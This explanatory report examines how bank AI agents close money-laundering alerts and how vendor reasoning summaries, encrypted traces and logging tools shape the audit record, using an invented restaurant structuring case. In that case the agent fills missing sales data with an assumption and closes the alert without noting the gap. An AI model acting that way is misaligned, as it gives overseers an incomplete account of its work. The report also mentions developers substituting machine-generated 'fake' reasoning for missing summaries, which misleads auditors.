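# Vendor-Written Reasoning Summaries in Bank Audit Logs

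## How a bank's AI agent reviews a money-laundering alert, and what the log is for

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. In most countries, banks must by law watch for it and report what they find to the authorities. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks meet it mainly by filing two kinds of report, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), part of the staff manual of the FDIC, one of the federal bank supervisors.

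A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not anything looks wrong. Banks may exempt certain customers, such as other banks, government bodies, listed companies and some established cash businesses. A suspicious activity report, or SAR, takes judgement, because the bank files one when it has reason to think that a transaction may be criminal. US institutions filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million SARs in 2025, according to a lawmakers' letter that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised. The $10,000 threshold still stood in June 2026, but it may change. That month the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the filing thresholds outdated in a letter to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

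People can avoid a fixed reporting threshold by keeping each cash deposit below it. Someone with $30,000 in cash can deposit $7,500 on each of four days without triggering a currency report. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is an offence under US law even if the money was obtained legally.

### From alert to disposition

US examiners, who inspect banks' controls and records, work from a common manual issued by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of the federal supervisors. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, describes how alerts arise. Sometimes a teller notices something odd or a subpoena arrives, but in a large bank, software does much of the monitoring. It takes deposits, withdrawals and transfers from the bank's core systems and runs them through filters.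 Some systems apply fixed rules, and others compare a customer with their own past activity or with similar customers. One of the manual's sample filters selects cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. The manual warns that a filter triggered only by amounts above $10,000 a day will miss the usual structuring pattern, in which amounts are slightly below that threshold.

A house sale, an inheritance or a gift can trigger an alert as easily as a crime can, so an alert means only that the bank should review the activity. The deadline for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) therefore starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, not when the alert appears. The bank then has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

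The reviewer opens the account history and the due-diligence file, which records what the bank knows about the customer's business and what activity it expects. The reviewer may also search the news or a subscription database, and writes down a conclusion. For most alerts, the legal test is whether the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of a reasonable explanation for the transaction. The bank does not have to prove or even identify a crime, because FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement.

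An alert has basically three possible dispositions. The reviewer can close it, escalate it to someone with more time or authority, or recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). One person or a committee then makes the final decision on whether to file. The SAR is an electronic form with a written narrative of what happened and why it looked suspicious. The bank must file one when suspected laundering or evasion of the reporting rules involves at least $5,000 in total. The report is confidential, and the bank may not tell the customer that it exists.

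The FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment". Two competent reviewers can reach different decisions on the same account, so it is useful to record how a reviewer reached theirs.

### Reasoning, tool calls and the loop between them

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, made up of reasoning tokens, before it gives its answer. Given a question about a shop's deposits, it might calculate a daily average, consider the effect of a holiday weekend, drop that idea, and then answer. The full trace is all of this intermediate text, word for word. The main commercial vendors do not release it to their customers.

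The model can read a bank's ledger only through tool calls. It writes a structured request, such as one for all cash deposits to a given account between two dates. Ordinary software runs the request on the bank's system and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

An agent is a model running in a loop. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace stolen cryptocurrency, formally describes this loop, and an agent for bank alerts can work the same way. At round *t*, the model receives the case, some written guidance, a description of each available tool, and the history so far, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. It then generates a decision, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, which is either one or more tool calls or a final submission. If the model calls tools, the software runs them and returns the results, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>. The history grows, and round *t* + 1 begins. The investigation ends when the model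 stops calling tools and submits a valid result.

A reasoning model can write intermediate text before each decision. If the model interprets a surprising or empty result, it does so in this text. A search that finds nothing still returns a response to the model, which may then try another source, flag the gap, or carry on with a guess.

The tools vary with the job. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a design for drafting compliance narratives, has one tool that extracts risk indicators from documents, another that searches outside sources such as sanctions alerts and negative news, and a third that looks for hidden links between accounts. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes a customer-checking agent in which the model chooses when to call its database tools. Under its standing instructions, the model must treat those tools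 as the only source of truth, avoid speculation and point out missing information. These instructions make guessing less likely but can't rule it out, because they are only text that the model reads.

### Agents that banks and developers have described

First National Bank of Omaha, which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses two agents from the software company Nasdaq Verafin. One does enhanced due diligence, the closer check banks give higher-risk customers, and the other works on sanctions alerts. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports that the agents cut the time spent on both tasks by 50%. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported the same reduction and included research on fraud and money-laundering alerts in it. The figure comes from the bank and its supplier, and it measures speed, not the quality of decisions.

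A second agent is more relevant here because it runs on a model from one of the large AI developers. In May 2026 the banking-technology company FIS (2026) announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent, built with Anthropic on its Claude models. When a case opens, the agent is meant to gather evidence from across the bank's systems, compare the activity with known laundering patterns, and bring the riskiest cases to an investigator. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first to work with it in development, and FIS planned general release for the second half of 2026. FIS promises to cut investigations "from days to minutes" in one paragraph of the announcement and "from hours to minutes" in another, so the saving is best read as a goal.

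The most detailed public description of the outcomes an agent can assign to a case comes from customer onboarding. One of the ten templates in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* is a screener for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity and risk checks on a new client. It reads the applicant's documents, applies the firm's rules and packages doubtful cases for compliance staff. Anthropic's *kyc-rules*, the instruction file for the rules step, allows four outcomes: clear, request documents, escalate for enhanced due diligence, or recommend declining. "Clear" is available only if the risk rating is low or medium, every required document has arrived and no escalation rule has fired. The agent must cite the rule and the supporting evidence for every rule outcome.

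Officially, people still make every decision. The KYC instructions say that the skill "never approves", and Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026) says that every output is staged for human sign-off. In the FIS announcement, an Anthropic executive promises that every decision stays with the investigator.

The value of a human sign-off depends on what the person signing has in front of them. Investigators used to gather the evidence themselves, but to save them that work, the agent now gathers it and often drafts a conclusion. An investigator reading the finished package may not notice that the sales figures are missing, which they would have known had they looked for the figures themselves. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, list three hazards of letting a model write freely here: invented facts, weak sourcing, and explanations that do not match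 what drove the decision. Their design makes the model cite its evidence and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. It then changes small facts in the case to test whether the recommendation and the stated reason change sensibly in response.

### The restaurant case

One example will serve from here on. It is an invention: no real bank, customer or log stands behind it.

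A restaurant makes nine cash deposits of about $9,500 each, totaling $85,500, on nine different days within a 21-day period. Each is under the $10,000 reporting threshold, so the bank files no currency transaction report. A filter for cash deposits just below the threshold raises an alert. The bank's agent, which runs on a commercial reasoning model, makes six tool calls to review it.

| Call | What the agent requests | What comes back |
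|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transactions behind the alert | Nine cash deposits, $85,500 in all |
| 2 | The customer file | A restaurant, with cash takings expected |
| 3 | Last year's sales figures | Figures on file |
| 4 | This year's sales figures | No data |
| 5 | Earlier alerts on the account | None |
| 6 | A news search on the business and its owner | Nothing adverse |

After the fourth call, the agent assumes that this year's sales match last year's. On that assumption, deposits averaging about $4,070 a day look ordinary for the business. The agent closes the alert as consistent with turnover and gives that reason in a short case note. A written rationale is a note like this one, which the agent writes in its visible output because the bank asks for it.

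The invented bank lets its agent close such alerts without prior sign-off, which is more autonomy than the FIS and Anthropic descriptions above give it. If the bank required sign-off, someone would simply read the record sooner.

The closure may well be right, since restaurants do take a lot of cash. But it has two weaknesses. The turnover figure is a year old, and the agent filled the gap with an assumption. And turnover, even if current, explains only the total. It does not explain why the deposits kept stopping just short of $10,000, which is what raised the alert in the first place. (There are innocent explanations for that too, such as an insurance limit on cash held in the safe, but the agent did not look for one.)

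### Who reads the log afterwards

The log is the stored record of what the agent did on the alert. Anthropic advertises a log in which compliance and engineering teams "can inspect every tool call and decision". Readers of these logs want to know broadly the same things, though they do not weigh them equally: what the agent looked at, what it decided, why, and whether somebody else can check.

The bank's own quality assurance staff, who are part of compliance, are usually the first to review the log. They take a sample of closed alerts and go through the work again. The list of tool calls and their results matters most to them. A careful checker who sees "no data" at call 4 and "consistent with turnover" in the note will ask which turnover the note means, but is unlikely to ask if the log holds only the note.

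An internal auditor cares less about this restaurant than about how many other alerts the agent closed based on figures it did not have, and whether anyone at the bank would have found out. To check this, the auditor needs records in a uniform format that can be searched by the thousand. The records also need to show which versions of the model and its instructions were in use, because a flaw may affect only one version.

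FFIEC tells outside examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for deciding whether to file a report, and to use individual decisions to test that process. If a bank followed a sound process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the missing report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. So a bank with a good record of its process can occasionally be wrong about a restaurant, usually without being criticised. FFIEC's checklist also directs examiners to check whether the bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file. Supervisors have since softened this. NCUA (2025), the credit-union supervisor, and other agencies said in joint guidance that banks are not required to document these decisions. The accounting firm Wipfli doubts that the expectation has really gone. Its *New SAR guidance* points to the many public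 enforcement actions that ordered banks to improve these records, and to the FFIEC manual's instruction that examiners sample the bank's research decisions.

Courts probably read the log least often. A private litigant who demands it will face the obstacle of SAR confidentiality, which covers even the fact that a bank did not file, and a closed alert tends to reveal that. A judge is more likely to see the log when the government prosecutes the customer or takes action against the bank. The question then is what the bank knew and when, but the people involved may have left and the model may no longer be in service. The court will want to know who or what wrote each part of the log, whether it dates from the time of the decision, and whether anyone has altered it.

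For the restaurant, a complete record of tool calls shows what the agent looked at, and the disposition field shows what it decided. A checker can repeat the six queries. It is harder to establish why the agent made its decision. It switched to last year's figures between the fourth call and the closing note, and any wording that would show whether it considered the gap or passed over it is in the full trace, which the bank does not receive.

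## What model vendors return: a summary, an encrypted copy, or nothing

The restaurant's bank uses a model that runs on the vendor's computers. The bank's software sends each request through an API, an interface that lets one company's programs use another's. The vendor returns a list of labelled blocks. One block may hold a tool call and another the case note. Each block has named fields that the vendor fills or leaves empty, and the bank can log only what arrives in those fields.

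### Four texts about one decision

Anthropic calls the full trace "thinking", OpenAI calls it "reasoning", and Google calls it "thoughts". Developers also call it the "raw chain of thought".

A vendor summary is a shorter text that the vendor returns in place of the full trace. The vendor runs a model or process, called a summarizer, to produce it.

An encrypted copy is the full trace in a form that only the vendor can read. The bank's software receives it as a long string of characters and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue its work.

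The reasoning model produces both the full trace and the written rationale, such as the restaurant's case note, but it writes the rationale for a reader.

In the restaurant case, the full trace might run to several hundred words after the fourth tool call. The model might note that this year's sales figures are missing, consider stopping to ask for them, decide that last year's will do, and divide $85,500 by 21. The vendor might summarize this as "I'm comparing the deposits with the restaurant's turnover." The model then writes in the case note that the deposits are consistent with turnover. The summary and the note are not independent evidence, because both come from the same trace, though a checker who reads them together may feel that one confirms the other.

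Someone reading a log can easily mistake a vendor summary for the model's own reasoning trace, because the summary is usually written in the first person. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models shows a sample response to a question about the capital of France, with a six-word answer and a summary of about 75 words. The summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. The samples in the equivalent guides, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, are also in the first person.

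Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. These are short notes that tell the person watching the agent what the model has just found and what it will do next. After the fourth call, the note might be "No sales figures for this year. Checking earlier alerts." The customer receives a summary of the note, normally a sentence or two. The model writes an update for a reader, as it does a written rationale, but the update arrives in the same kind of block as the reasoning. OpenAI puts its equivalent notes in the visible output, where they can carry the label "commentary", while the finished answer carries the label "final_answer".

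### Why vendors withhold the full trace

OpenAI hid the full trace from the start, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave its reasons as user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages, which it tried to partly offset by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

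Anthropic at first returned the full thinking from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but replaced it with a summary in the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI argues that it can search a model's trace for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, if the trace is readable and faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. This requires letting the model write freely, because training it to keep its trace compliant may change the trace without changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore decided not to train policy compliance or user preferences into the trace, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text that could result.

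This is a good argument against training the trace but a weaker one for hiding it from a bank. The bank has the legal duty to review the alert, and it would want to know whether the agent noticed the missing sales figures. A vendor searching for manipulation has little reason to look for that. OpenAI could reply that customers who saw the traces would complain, which would create pressure to clean up the traces through training. That may be true, but a compliance department is a small audience and unlikely to be shocked by what it reads.

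Unfiltered reasoning can also contain material that a model should not give to a customer. Anthropic may have this in mind when it writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", though the phrase could also refer to copying by rivals. But a vendor can withhold only the dangerous parts, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full thinking except for passages withheld on safety grounds and replaced with redacted blocks. Any filter will miss some dangerous material, but routine reasoning, such as adding up a restaurant's takings, hardly needs filtering.

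Competition has most visibly shaped the current rules. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and a full trace is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. OpenAI now removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model, or another organization or user, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

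A bank that reviews alerts loses the reasoning record even though it is not building a rival model, and it pays for the text it cannot see. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* when o1 came out. In a sample response from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of the company's guide, hidden reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86%. A vendor cannot tell from a request whether the customer is a bank or a competitor, so a bank would probably have to negotiate any exception in its contract.

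Google has put more weight on user experience. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on its developer forum, customers complained that AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini models, no longer showed raw thoughts. Google had already removed them from the API. A Google representative defended summaries in the consumer app, where very few people read the thoughts, but accepted that developers had a good case for seeing the raw version. The representative could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more within their reasoning and people need to trace it. A bank's need for an audit record is a good example of that need.

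Vendors can also leave out the summary. According to Anthropic, the main benefit is that the visible answer starts to arrive sooner. This matters much less to a bank that has weeks to file a report than to someone waiting in a chat window.

### Why the bank receives an encrypted copy

Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that vendors who guard the trace still send it to customers in encrypted form because they do not always keep a conversation on their own machines between requests. Some customers do not allow them to retain any data, and others prefer to manage the conversation in their own software. The customer's software must then keep the whole conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, and send it back with the next request.

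The bank's software sends the restaurant alert to the model, which writes some reasoning and requests the transactions behind the alert. The vendor's response ends there, because the search has to run on the bank's system. The bank's software runs the search and sends a new request containing the conversation so far, the search result and the encrypted copy of the reasoning. The vendor decrypts the copy and puts the original reasoning back into the text the model reads, so the model can continue. Google's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted string to a "save state", like a saved position in a computer game.

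If the agent makes its six tool calls one at a time, the vendor sends seven responses, six with a tool call and one with the case note. Each can carry its own encrypted copy of the reasoning. The log may then hold seven long strings that nobody at the bank can read.

The vendor can detect tampering with the encrypted data. Green, a cryptographer, found that any change to it produced an error when he sent it back. Anthropic and Google call the encrypted string a signature, but Green tested Anthropic's version and found no true digital signature, which would let an outsider verify who wrote the reasoning. It seems that only the vendor can check or decrypt the string.

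Vendors also restrict where an encrypted copy will work. Only the Claude model that wrote a thinking block, and certain other Claude models, can read it. Blocks from four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. These rules suit an ongoing conversation, but a bank that stored the blocks for years might find that no model in service could still read them.

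### Anthropic

Claude returns reasoning in a thinking block. The block's `thinking` field is for readable text, and its `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The `display` setting controls the readable field, and Anthropic states that none of its values returns the full trace.

On Claude 5 and later models, the default setting is "omitted", which returns an empty readable field and the encrypted copy. The customer must choose "summarized" to get a vendor summary. On older models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, "summarized" was the default. A bank that relied on that default would stop receiving summaries after moving its agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, even though the agent kept working. Whoever builds the agent chooses the setting, so a bank that buys a finished product, such as the FIS agent, may have to ask its supplier.

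Anthropic states that the summary comes from a different model than the one the customer called. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it, and the summary does not affect what the agent does next. Anthropic also says that summarizing preserves the key ideas, but that claim is only as reliable as the tests behind it. On Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a reader of an old log could wrongly conclude that the model began carefully and then hurried.

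Even under the "summarized" setting, some reasoning may come without readable text. If the model answers a simple request directly, it writes no intermediate text and the response contains no thinking block. If Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the response includes a redacted block that contains only encrypted data. An empty field, a missing block and a redacted block have different causes, but a bank cannot tell them apart if it logs only the readable text.

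Progress updates make the readable field harder to interpret. Under "omitted", both the updates and the reasoning blocks are empty. Under "updates", a newer value still in beta, Anthropic returns text only for the updates, so any text must come from an update. Under "summarized", both contain text in the same format, so customers cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the restaurant log contains "No sales figures for this year. Checking earlier alerts" just before the fifth call. Under "summarized", this could summarize either the model's reasoning about the missing figures or a status update for whoever was watching. Only the first would show that the model considered the missing figures while deciding what to do. A missing update proves little, because the model can skip any update and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls. If a response breaks off early, the block may contain a stock sentence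 reporting the interruption, which is neither reasoning nor an update.

The strongest models, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject requests to switch reasoning off. The smaller Haiku 5.5 accepts them except at its two highest effort settings. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a response.

Anthropic also limits what a customer can ask for in a written rationale. On several recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, a request to include the internal reasoning in the visible answer may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". A bank would probably do better to ask for the reasons and evidence behind a disposition than for a transcript of how the model reached it.

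### OpenAI

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its models, including the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its main interface, the Responses API, returns a reasoning item with a `summary` field and, in some cases, an `encrypted_content` field.

OpenAI leaves the summary empty unless the customer requests one, and it may require the customer to verify its organization first. The value "auto" selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model, while "concise" and "detailed" work only on some models. A request does not guarantee a summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found that o3, an older model, often returned none. OpenAI said that a model generated o1's summaries. Its current guide mentions several summarizers but is less specific than Anthropic's about what they are.

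Whether the bank receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning depends on who stores the conversation. If OpenAI stores it, the bank's software can send the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI retrieves the reasoning. If the bank turns storage off, or has an agreement that OpenAI retains no data, OpenAI returns the encrypted copy by default. Customers previously had to request it, as OpenAI explained in its guide for GPT-5.5. A bank with a strict data policy may therefore log the whole trace in a form it cannot read, while a bank with a looser policy logs only an identifier.

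A bank's privacy measures can cause a model to lose its earlier reasoning. On GPT-6.2 and later models, if the bank's software masks a customer's name in an earlier tool result before sending the conversation back, OpenAI removes the reasoning that came after the edit, and the model continues without it. The response can include a notice of the removal and its cause, but the bank's software has to check for it. A similar check on Anthropic's recent models can reject the whole request.

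GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do not let customers turn reasoning off. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A checker who sees a count of 12,000 next to a three-sentence summary would at least have some idea of how much text is hidden.

### Google

Google's newer interface, the Interactions API, returns reasoning in thought steps with two fields. The `signature` is always present, even when the model has reasoned very little. Google returns a `summary` only if the customer sets `thinking_summaries` to "auto", and even then the field may be empty if the model did not reason enough to produce a summary or if the thought consists of an image. These rules cover Gemini 4 Argon, whose default reasoning level is medium and whose lowest is low.

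Google describes its signature as an encrypted representation of the model's "internal reasoning state". Anthropic more specifically describes its own as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Without decrypting Google's string, a bank cannot tell whether it contains the trace word for word or something else that serves the same purpose.

It is also less clear which model writes Google's summaries. Google says its models generate full thoughts "and then output summaries", which suggests that the reasoning model summarizes its own thoughts. On the developer forum, Google's representative called the summary "purely cosmetic" and said that Google returns it after the fact, without affecting the model's performance. That description would fit a separate summarizer at least as well. Like the other vendors, Google charges for the full thoughts. Its sample response to a small logic puzzle used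 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens.

Google's older interface has no separate thought blocks to hold the signature, so it attaches the signature to another part of the response, such as a tool call or the last piece of text. If the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first includes the signature. A bank that logs its tool calls in full may therefore be storing encrypted reasoning without knowing it.

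Google's practice may have an exception. Google's *Thinking*, a guide for its cloud customers, says they can inspect "the full thinking process" in a tool called Agent Studio. This may mean the full trace or just the complete summary. Either way, it would be more useful for a developer testing a few cases than for an agent that handles thousands of alerts through the API.

### Open-weight models

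A bank can avoid these restrictions by running an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The bank can then store all the intermediate text, because the model produces it on the bank's own machines. In the restaurant's case, a checker could read the text after the fourth call to see whether the model mentioned the missing sales figures.

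OpenAI's format for reasoning items has a `content` field alongside the summary and the encrypted copy. A developer noted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, that this field is for the full, unencrypted reasoning text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. So the format can already carry readable reasoning, but OpenAI chooses not to return it for its commercial models.

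The bank would have to take over work a vendor now does, such as providing the computers and keeping the model secure. If it pays another company to host the model, it will again see only what that company passes on.

The table compares a leading model from each vendor with an open-weight model on the bank's own machines.

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Open-weight model |
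|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable full trace | No | No | Not through the API | Yes |
| Default content of the readable field | Empty | Empty | Empty | Full trace, if the bank's software keeps it |
| How to get a vendor summary | Set `display` to "summarized" | Set `summary` to "auto" | Set `thinking_summaries` to "auto" | Not needed |
| Author of the summary | A different model | A summarizer, not further identified | Unclear | None |
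| Encrypted copy | In `signature` | In `encrypted_content`, by default if OpenAI does not store the conversation | In `signature`, in every thought step | None needed |
| Can the customer turn reasoning off? | No | No | No; lowest level is "low" | Depends on the model |

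## What ends up in the bank's log

A bank's log holds a copy of the vendor's response after several programs have handled it. In the restaurant case, the response may first pass through a gateway, a program that lets the bank reach several vendors in one common format. The bank's agent software then reads the response, runs any tool call and writes a record. A tracing tool may write a second record for the engineers who keep the system running. Each program has its own defaults and can drop or rename a field.

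### One alert, four records

In this invented example, the model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens over the seven responses it needs to close the restaurant alert. The vendor's summary of that reasoning, if the bank gets one, is 800 tokens long, and the case note is 150. The bank's database has a `reasoning` column and a `case_note` column. The four versions below differ only in the `reasoning` column and the encrypted copy. The six tool calls, the "no data" after the fourth, the case note and the disposition stay the same.

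| | Default settings | Summary requested | Case note saved as "reasoning" | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in `reasoning` | None | 800 tokens | 150 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Who wrote it | Nobody | The vendor's summarizer | The reasoning model, for a reader | The reasoning model, as it worked |
| What it contains about turnover | Nothing | "I'm comparing the deposits with the restaurant's turnover." | "Deposits are consistent with turnover." | "No sales figures for this year. Could stop and ask. Last year's will do. 85,500 / 21 is about 4,071." |
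| Encrypted copy | Yes, if the bank keeps it | Yes, if the bank keeps it | Yes, if the bank keeps it | None |

With default settings, a checker can see from the log that the fourth call found nothing, that the agent closed the alert anyway, and that there is no account of what happened in between.

The requested summary is a fifth as long as the trace. That is easily long enough to mention the missing sales figures, but whether it does depends on the summarizer.

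A developer can save the case note as "reasoning" without bad intentions. The developer finds that the reasoning column is always empty, asks the agent to explain its decision, and stores the explanation there. The bank then has the same 150 tokens in two columns, so a checker who compares them will find that the reasoning supports the note perfectly. I think this is the worst of the four records because it looks complete but holds no more information than the default one.

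Only the open-weight record shows that the model detected the gap and continued anyway. It is also long enough that, at roughly three words to four tokens, fifty sampled alerts would give a checker about 150,000 words to read. The bank also has to make sure it saves this text. As the software developer Armin Ronacher explains, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models write their reasoning as ordinary text in an "analysis" channel, and a parser separates it from the final answer. If the bank's software stores only the final answer, the `reasoning` column is empty again.

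The vendors' labels help only a little in telling summaries from full reasoning. OpenAI labels summaries `summary_text` and uses `reasoning_text` for readable reasoning, which its GPT-OSS models supply, according to the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Anthropic's `thinking` field held the full trace in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but now holds a summary, so a bank that logged output from both periods may have two kinds of text under one field name.

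### When a requested summary does not arrive

A bank that requests summaries will probably still have some records with an empty field. In July 2025 a developer reported in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that more than 90% of responses from o3 lacked the detailed summary they had requested. The posted example contains a tool call, a count of 512 reasoning tokens and an empty summary. Another developer was getting summaries about a quarter of the time. OpenAI attributed the problem to the model's behaviour and said it occurred more often in long conversations and when the model called tools before writing its final text. OpenAI said it had rolled back the change responsible, but developers replied that summaries were still missing, and some reported the same problem with GPT-5.

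In a later reply in the o3 thread, OpenAI called the omissions "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools, and suggested leaving tools out. An agent that checks for money laundering needs tools to read the bank's ledger, so it can't do this. By then OpenAI had introduced a better summary process for its GPT-5 models, but a developer who asked about GPT-5.2 was told to still expect occasional empty summaries, again mostly with tools.

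One developer in the thread had noticed that summaries usually came before a text answer but were often missing directly before a tool call. In the restaurant case, the model deals with the missing sales figures directly before its fifth tool call. If the same happened here, the bank would receive a summary of the reasoning behind the closing note but nothing about the step where the agent settled for last year's figures.

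In late March 2026, OpenAI's `concise` setting began returning empty reasoning summaries on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, while `auto` and `detailed` still worked. A developer reported the fault in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* after using the setting without trouble for several weeks. Another forum user reproduced it and passed it on to OpenAI. The affected responses were marked "completed" and carried no error, so a bank whose software checked only for errors would have kept filing empty records.

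Google's summaries have also gone missing. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a user of Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported that summaries suddenly stopped arriving with ordinary requests but still came when the software streamed the response piece by piece.

Forum posts like these show that summaries are sometimes missing, but they are a poor guide to how often, since people whose summaries arrive have no reason to post. The posts also concern older models, and GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 may return summaries more reliably.

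An empty field can also have more ordinary causes. A GPT-5 user who set the reasoning effort to "minimal" requested a summary, received none, and posted the question *Does setting "reasoning.effort": "minimal" suppress reasoning summaries?* on the forum. With Claude, if the bank's software switches the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the API silently turns reasoning off for that request, so there is no reasoning to summarize.

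The bank's own code can also lose material that did arrive. Anthropic warns that software that keeps only blocks of type `thinking` silently drops redacted blocks. Anthropic is concerned that this will make the next request malformed, but it also leaves auditors with no sign in the log that the vendor withheld something.

Someone may also be tempted to fill in an empty summary. One developer in the o3 thread added a second language model that generated what the developer called "fake" reasoning for the user interface whenever the summary was empty. This is fairly harmless in a consumer app. But if a bank's case screen did the same and the software saved the screen's contents, the log would contain an account of the restaurant decision by a model that never had access to the reasoning behind it, and nothing in the column would distinguish that account from a genuine vendor summary.

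### Summaries that change while the model stays the same

A summarizer is a language model with a prompt, and the vendor can change either. AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) states that the prompt for Claude's summarizer "is subject to change" but does not commit AWS to notifying customers when it changes.

If 30% of the bank's summaries mention missing data in spring and only 10% do in autumn, the agent may have become careless, the bank's data may have improved, or the vendor may have told the summarizer to be brief. The bank can't tell which from the log, because the model version attached to each response identifies the reasoning model. The sample responses that OpenAI and Anthropic publish have no field for the summarizer's version.

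OpenAI planned to extend its new summary process for GPT-5 to o3 and o3-pro, which customers were already using. A bank running o3 could have seen its summaries change even if it had changed nothing itself.

The summary a bank receives can also depend on which product the request goes through. *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* reports that on July 9, 2026, empty placeholders replaced the summaries in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that after a fix the summaries returned as headings only. It also describes a test in which a developer sent the same puzzle about twelve coins to the same model through Codex and through the paid API, requesting detailed summaries both times. Codex returned five headings, among them "Polishing complete 12-coin weighing strategy with proofs", and the API returned whole paragraphs. A bank that buys a finished agent may not know which product its supplier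 sends requests through.

### What gateways and tracing tools keep

Gateways such as LiteLLM hide the differences between vendors, which helps developers but makes auditing harder. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes a single field, `reasoning_content`, that holds text from every vendor, including full traces from GPT-OSS and summaries of Claude's reasoning. LiteLLM defines the field as "the reasoning content from the model", which is wrong for Claude, because a different model writes the summary. For OpenAI's models, a request in the older chat format automatically asks for a summary only if the bank has switched that option on.

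Some software built for OpenAI's older format also ignores Claude's thinking blocks and loses them between tool calls. Older Claude setups then return an error on the next request. LiteLLM has a setting that avoids the error by removing the thinking instruction for that turn, so the model answers without reasoning. The effect may differ on Claude 5 and later models, which reason by default. Removing the instruction would presumably also remove the request for a summary, so the model would reason but the bank would get an empty field. In both cases the agent continues, and the restaurant record has no reasoning summary for that call.

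The gateway may also change the bank's request. If a model does not accept the requested level of reasoning effort, LiteLLM can send the nearest level the model does accept, such as "high" instead of "medium". The change appears in LiteLLM's log only if the bank has turned on sufficiently detailed logging. A record built from the bank's original request would show an effort setting that the vendor never received.

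Tracing tools are instead meant to help engineers find faults and slow spots. They record each operation as a "span", an entry with a start, an end and some labelled details. Many follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard whose *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a tool should record when software calls a language model. By default, the conventions leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs, because such text is bulky and often sensitive, and people who are allowed to see operational data are often not allowed to see customer data.

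For the restaurant, a trace at the default settings would show which model the bank called, how many tokens it used and the names of the six tools. It would not contain the details of any search, the "no data" result or the case note, because tool arguments, tool results and messages are opt-in. A bank that relied on its tracing tool for an audit trail would therefore lack the evidence that lets a checker spot the weak point in this case. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. That would suit a bank well, but someone would have to set it up.

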